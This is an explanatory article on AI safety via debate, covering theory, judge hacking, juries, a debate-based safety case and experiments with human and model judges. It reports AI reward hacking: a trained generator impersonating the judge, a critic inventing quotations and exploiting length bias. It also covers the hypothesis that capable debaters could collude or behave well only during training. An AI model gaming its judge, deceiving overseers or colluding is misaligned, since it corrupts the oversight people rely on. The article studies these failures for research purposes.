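Suppose Alice offers an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and neither debater knows where the flaw is. Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Bob can therefore reject the conclusion without rejecting any particular step. To win, Alice has to show that some of Bob's estimates are wrong, which is hard because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

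This protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses. In ordinary recursive debate, a dishonest debater could use little computing power to give the honest one a problem that no computer could solve in a reasonable time.

The main assumption is that a correct argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change its conclusion. Without this assumption, if all 1,000 of Alice's steps in the example above were true, Bob could still give the same estimates, and an honest Alice would have to prove that each step was nearly certain rather than 99.9% likely. An argument that holds if at least 900 of 1,000 independent observations are accurate doesn't have this problem, because its conclusion is the same whether each observation is 99.9% or 100% certain.

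Irving adds that the prover must know how to answer the subclaims correctly. Without this requirement, a mathematician could meet the stability condition by rewriting a problem in a form that produces plenty of independent evidence but that the prover could not work out.

The protocol therefore deals with obfuscation partly by sacrificing some honest arguments. If a true conclusion depends on a long chain in which every link must hold, the honest side may lose. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and a proof can't establish how many do. Irving has called for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. In his view, earlier experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect the problem.

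### How much of a transcript a judge must inspect

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) examine how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must inspect, in the debate transcript or the input itself, to be sure of deciding correctly.

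Their method, cross-examination, is simple. Imagine the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and ignores everything else. With $s$ gates, the judge inspects at most

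$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a circuit with 1,024 gates, that is 10 bits for the gate's number and 3 for the check.

The researchers then apply the same trick to the judge's own reasoning. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. This gives the main theorem:

$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \leq O(\log n)\}$$

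Here $f$ is a problem, $n$ is the length of its input and $DQC$ is its Debate Query Complexity. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a fixed set of hints, of polynomial length, for each input length. If efficient debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't do much better, because any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the input requires inspecting at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

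For a million-bit input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20 bits. That is $\log_2$ of a million, the minimum, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of it. If the judge's calculation needs $n^2$ gates, for instance, the formula gives about 43 bits, which is still tiny.

They also write that the human cost grows with $\log n$, but the theorem doesn't measure how long a person would spend reading:

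- The judge is a program that already knows the layout of the circuit. A person who looked at 43 bits from the middle of a transcript would have no idea what they meant. To judge a sentence in a contract, someone has to read the sentence and probably the definitions it relies on.
- The count leaves out the length of the transcript. Alice may have to write out millions of gate values, and Bob has to check them.
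- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. This is the assumption that obfuscated arguments undermine.
- The proof leaves out questions that only human judgement can answer.

The researchers list the last two points among their open problems and also ask whether debates between real language models would need as few queries.

### Judge hacking and juries

All of these results depend on the judge getting the final step right. Reward hacking means learning to score well with a flawed judge or measure without doing the task better. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater does this by exploiting a judge's errors. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

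Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The researchers also pointed out that a judge might not understand the disputed step. Two debaters could narrow a proof of several thousand pages to a single inference that still involves concepts the judge has never heard of.

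A judge who is usually right can still be easy to exploit, because the debaters choose which claim the judge sees, and the ruling on that one claim decides the whole debate. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, and these errors are scattered at random. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 claims, the probability that the judge is wrong about at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With 1,000 claims, at least one such error is almost certain.

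According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. It also argues that what matters is how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could lead them to, rather than on average.

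In the example, suppose three judges decide by majority, and each is wrong about 1% of claims independently of the others. The majority is then wrong about only 0.03% of claims:

| Claims the debater can choose from | Chance that one judge is wrong about at least one | Chance that a jury of three is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 26% |

A jury makes the search harder, but a debater with enough options may still succeed. If all three judges err in the same 1% of cases, the jury is no better than one judge, a problem Voudouris and colleagues warn about. As with votes among agents, mixing model families did not by itself make judges' errors independent in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

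How to design such juries is mostly undecided. Voudouris and colleagues ask whether to weight votes by confidence, how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should talk before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, going from three AI jurors to seven did not reliably improve results. But the debaters defended assigned statements and had not been trained to exploit the judges, so the experiments did not test juries against the kind of attack that worries Voudouris and colleagues.

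### Systems far more capable than people

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a case built on debate would need:

- debate itself, as the training method;
- a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, so that a model can't keep a bad habit by never trying the alternative;
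- a solution to obfuscated arguments;
- good human input.

They argue that these requirements together would make training reward what its designers want. If training also continues while the system is in use, they expect the model to behave well enough for low-stakes work, where no single mistake is a disaster. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the third requirement, and judge hacking threatens the fourth.

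Researchers disagree about whether this approach could work for AI systems far more capable than people. In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist of the organization Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of the event, Yudkowsky opens by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably cannot align superhuman AI. Irving signals strong disagreement.

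The best argument for Irving's position is that, in theory, a debate's judge doesn't have to be as capable as the debaters, just as a novice who could never match a Go champion can still count the score at the end of a game. If each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, making both more capable also makes each a better check on the other, whereas an overseer evaluating a single system alone would fall further behind as that system improved.

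Probably the strongest objection is in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which argues that sufficiently intelligent systems that people set against each other may find ways to cooperate. A system reviewing another's dangerous design could let it pass in return for a share of whatever the design achieves. In a debate, one debater would notice the other's lie and say nothing, and the judge would see two experts in agreement.

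The theorems don't address this objection, because they assume that each debater plays to win. The exploration guarantee in the safety case would help if it could be achieved. If Bob reliably tried exposing Alice during training, he would be rewarded for it and would learn not to stay silent. But a system capable enough to recognize training might compete during it and cooperate with its opponent later, when a single success could be worth more to it than any number of lost debates. Limiting the safety case to low-stakes work avoids relying on debate in that situation, but excludes the uses that concern Yudkowsky most.

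## Debate as a method of AI oversight: the experiments

The theorems describe what ideal debaters could achieve. Only experiments can show whether real judges decide better after reading a debate, and whether training AI systems to win debates improves their answers. Researchers check the verdicts by using questions that they can answer but the judge usually can't.

### What the experiments measure

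The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. To find out how much debate adds, researchers compare this with judges' accuracy when they work alone and when they use consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge for a single answer.

Researchers normally assign the consultant's answer at random, so half the time it argues for a wrong one. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, one debater always defends the right one. Some experiments therefore use "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, which is closer to how people use AI assistants.

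Experiments that train the debaters also measure the accuracy of the debaters' own answers. People would use the trained system without holding a debate, so these answers may matter more than the judge's verdicts.

Many experiments give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In the design from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show verified quotations from it to a judge who hasn't read it. This imitates the gap between an expert and a layperson, but the judge may improve only because the debaters supply the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. This matters for oversight because someone supervising an advanced AI may have the whole contract or program and still not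 understand it.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

In the first experiments with stories, in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between people helped judges more than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 were not effective. Many of the judges' mistakes after consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

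Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that work, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no hidden information. On these tasks, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

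A 2023 attempt to train models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an improvement using self-play, in which a model debates against itself and learns from the verdicts.

### People as judges

People often have opinions about a question before any debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged factual claims, for instance that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave an initial verdict, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

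| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the mainstream judges. For the sceptics, the difference could be chance.

The overall lead depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. The detailed results imply that judges were right about 84% of the time after a consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time after one argued for a falsehood. If consultants were right with probability $x$ and judges responded to them in the same way, accuracy would be about

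$$0.374 + 0.465x$$

This exceeds debate's 70.1% when $x$ is above 0.70. Debate therefore looks better when nobody can trust the adviser, but a judge might do just as well with a single adviser that is usually right.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). A lower score is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

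Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computers, and ran five versions of the experiment with 507 people. Participants first chose between two statements, for example that the Joint European Torus had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, or that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and participants chose again.

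Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random guesses afterwards would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points on average. Final accuracy was about nine points higher after debate than after consultancy. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance for a gap of that size.

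In another version, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests they had learned something about the subject but was not significantly better than guessing.

Judges' confidence after the debate helped indicate whether their verdicts were right. In the pooled data, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These high-confidence verdicts made up only 27.6% of the total.

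The researchers also combined people into juries. After the debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3%. These percentages would fit 72 juries, in which case the weighted vote got only two more right. Meeting to discuss a debate they had read did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

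Debaters can also win people over by how they present an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary uses of jargon may have less effect.

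### Language models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a large training run, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
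| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate. A debate could still mislead them, since one debater in each pair argued for something false. Consultancy also misled Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

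The researchers used a system prompt to give the judge models a false general belief about the subject, so that they would have more to learn. Debate then made some models more accurate and others less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

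AI juries gained little from discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In juries of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6%. In juries of seven mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. The mixed jurors also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason they did better.

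### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a weak AI judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and both may then continue the argument. A weaker model, which can see everything the debaters see, judges whether the solution is right. For comparison, the researchers used open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

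They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying right solutions and wrong ones. Accuracy can overstate the performance of a judge that approves every solution. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, that judge's accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 37.8%.

In a longer report on the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers give results for eight combinations of models and tasks:

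| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
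| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

The researchers count five of these combinations as successes for debate over consultancy. One of them, gpt-oss on maths, counts as a success only because the proposer's defence made the judge worse in consultancy. A judge that read only the solution did as well as one that read a full debate.

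In the other four, a single critique provided nearly all the gain. The critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, for example by finding an input on which a program fails. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer who only needs a verdict could save money by leaving them out.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic writes instead of summarizing it. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking in at least 91% of cases.

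Even those judges may rely on the critic too much. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which gained most on code, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This gap is partly because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But the researchers conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge copying a critic that is better at classifying.

The size of the gains also depends on the prompt and the measure. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the code gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. A commenter on the report objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that splits its verdicts evenly. The researchers then calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. By this measure, the five combinations still gained 5.8 to 14.3 points over consultancy.

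The same commenter wrote that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer, and the researchers accepted the point. Nobody was trying to fool the judge, so the experiment is better evidence for independent checking than for Irving and colleagues' claim that competition exposes lies.

### Training a solver and a critic together

A judge that works well before training may fail once a model has spent thousands of attempts learning what the judge likes. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model by rewarding outputs that an AI judge approves. The experiment used competition-style maths problems and worked as follows:

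1. Alice, the generator, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards in both roles.

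Alice and Bob were the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that score and soon passed it. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded Alice for correct answers.

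| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. This is a gain of about two points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because their method treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

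The results after the peak matter more. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while her reward kept rising. Developers would want to use debate on tasks without an answer key, where they could see the reward but not the accuracy, so they would not know when to stop training. A method that peaks and then deteriorates could therefore leave them with a worse model than one that peaks slightly lower and stays there.

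The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - sa}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\,a(1-a)}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of Alice's answers that are right, $a$ is the share that the judge approves, and $b$ is the share that are both right and approved. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first the judge approves 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so $s = 0.7$, $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.65$ and the MCC is 0.63. After Alice learns to sound convincing, the judge approves 69 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from about 0.75 to 0.97 although she solves no more problems, and the MCC drops to 0.14.

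In the actual experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. One of Alice's tricks without a critic was to write comments impersonating the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice had to face Bob, she did not develop the habit of impersonating either of them, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

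### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for going over, which kept the contest balanced. They believe that without some such restriction, training with debate will by default teach the players to exploit the judge. However, the limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

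The instruction to be honest had little lasting effect. Most versions of Bob's prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he received more reward for objecting. Some of his objections identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

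Training with the reward also taught Alice to solve the problems even when the researchers had told her to give wrong answers. They consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge, bringing accuracy close to that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Replies made no difference with the stronger judge, which was already reliable, or in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critic had no reason to bluff.

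A further test suggests a limit on what critics can achieve. When the researchers trained Bob separately with the true answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But Bob improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

### Other results from training

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the generator also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that Wells and colleagues used a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that could already solve most of the problems, and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. This may explain part of the difference. If most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for rejections has to attack correct solutions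 most of the time.

The generator can improve even when the judge becomes less accurate. If the critic makes the judge reject most solutions, but the judge still rejects wrong ones slightly more often than correct ones, correct solutions receive more reward on average, so training favours them. Developers who only want a better generator might accept this, but it would be a poor result for those who also want to use the critic or rely on the judge's verdicts.

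Training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment imitated it in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model scored every combination. They could then calculate what would happen if the generator drew $n$ solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the chance of submitting the one with rank $k$ is

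$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked if $n = 1$ and an 18% chance if $n = 10$. Raising $n$ puts more pressure on the judge, as training would, without changing the model.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting the critic choose its most effective critique made no measurable difference. A reply from the generator helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on mathematical proofs, where more private thinking worked better than debate. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, partly because each cost about $500.

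These results leave it unclear whether the critic needs training. In the Google DeepMind researchers' preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the generator has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may help only once the generator starts exploiting an untrained one.

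### Advisers who try to settle their differences

A judge who cannot follow an argument between experts might prefer them to sort it out themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure for this:

1. Two advisers answer a question independently, and the procedure continues if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
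3. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, stopping if they agree.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one adviser was initially right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
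|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

After a debate, these judges were about as accurate as if they had chosen between the advisers' answers at random. They were much more accurate on average after the advisers collaborated, but the whole advantage over separate advice came from one pair of advisers. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when they saw two separate opinions than when the advisers talked to each other.

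The judge contributed almost nothing to the collaborative method. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their agreed answer 605 out of 607 times. The method is therefore closer to multi-agent debate than to oversight, and it has the same risk of false consensus. When GPT-4o faced a disagreement, about half of its changes of answer were from wrong to right, but 36% were from right to wrong.

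Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest. An adviser trying to mislead the judge could persuade the other to agree, and a judge that accepts nearly every consensus would not notice. Collaboration also helped mainly when the judge was weak. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better after collaboration than after debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better after debate.

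### Why the results differ

Differences in what judges already know explain some of the conflicting results. Carro and colleagues' human and AI judges read the same debates, but the people started near 50% and most of the models above 80%, so the people had more to learn. Judges who can't see the story they are asked about also have more to learn, because a single quotation can settle a question they could otherwise only guess at.

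A judge gains little from debate if it is too weak to check the arguments, as Gemma-3-4B was, or if it is as good as the critic. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results fit this pattern. But human judges still benefited, though they are presumably further behind the debaters than any of the model judges. Carro and colleagues note that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions directly.

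Results with untrained debaters are weak evidence about trained ones, because training gives debaters a chance to find the judge's weaknesses. The rules of the debate can remove some of those weaknesses. In the story experiments, certified quotations limited what a dishonest debater could invent. Bob had no such restriction, and he made up quotations from Alice's solution that a simple program could have checked.

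The form of the task can also remove debate's main advantage, which is that, in theory, the judge only has to rule on one disputed step. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so the judge sometimes had to solve the whole problem itself.

Nearly all of these tasks have answers that researchers can look up or check with a program. Developers hope to use debate for work such as planning experiments or weighing values, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. None of these experiments trained debaters on such work.
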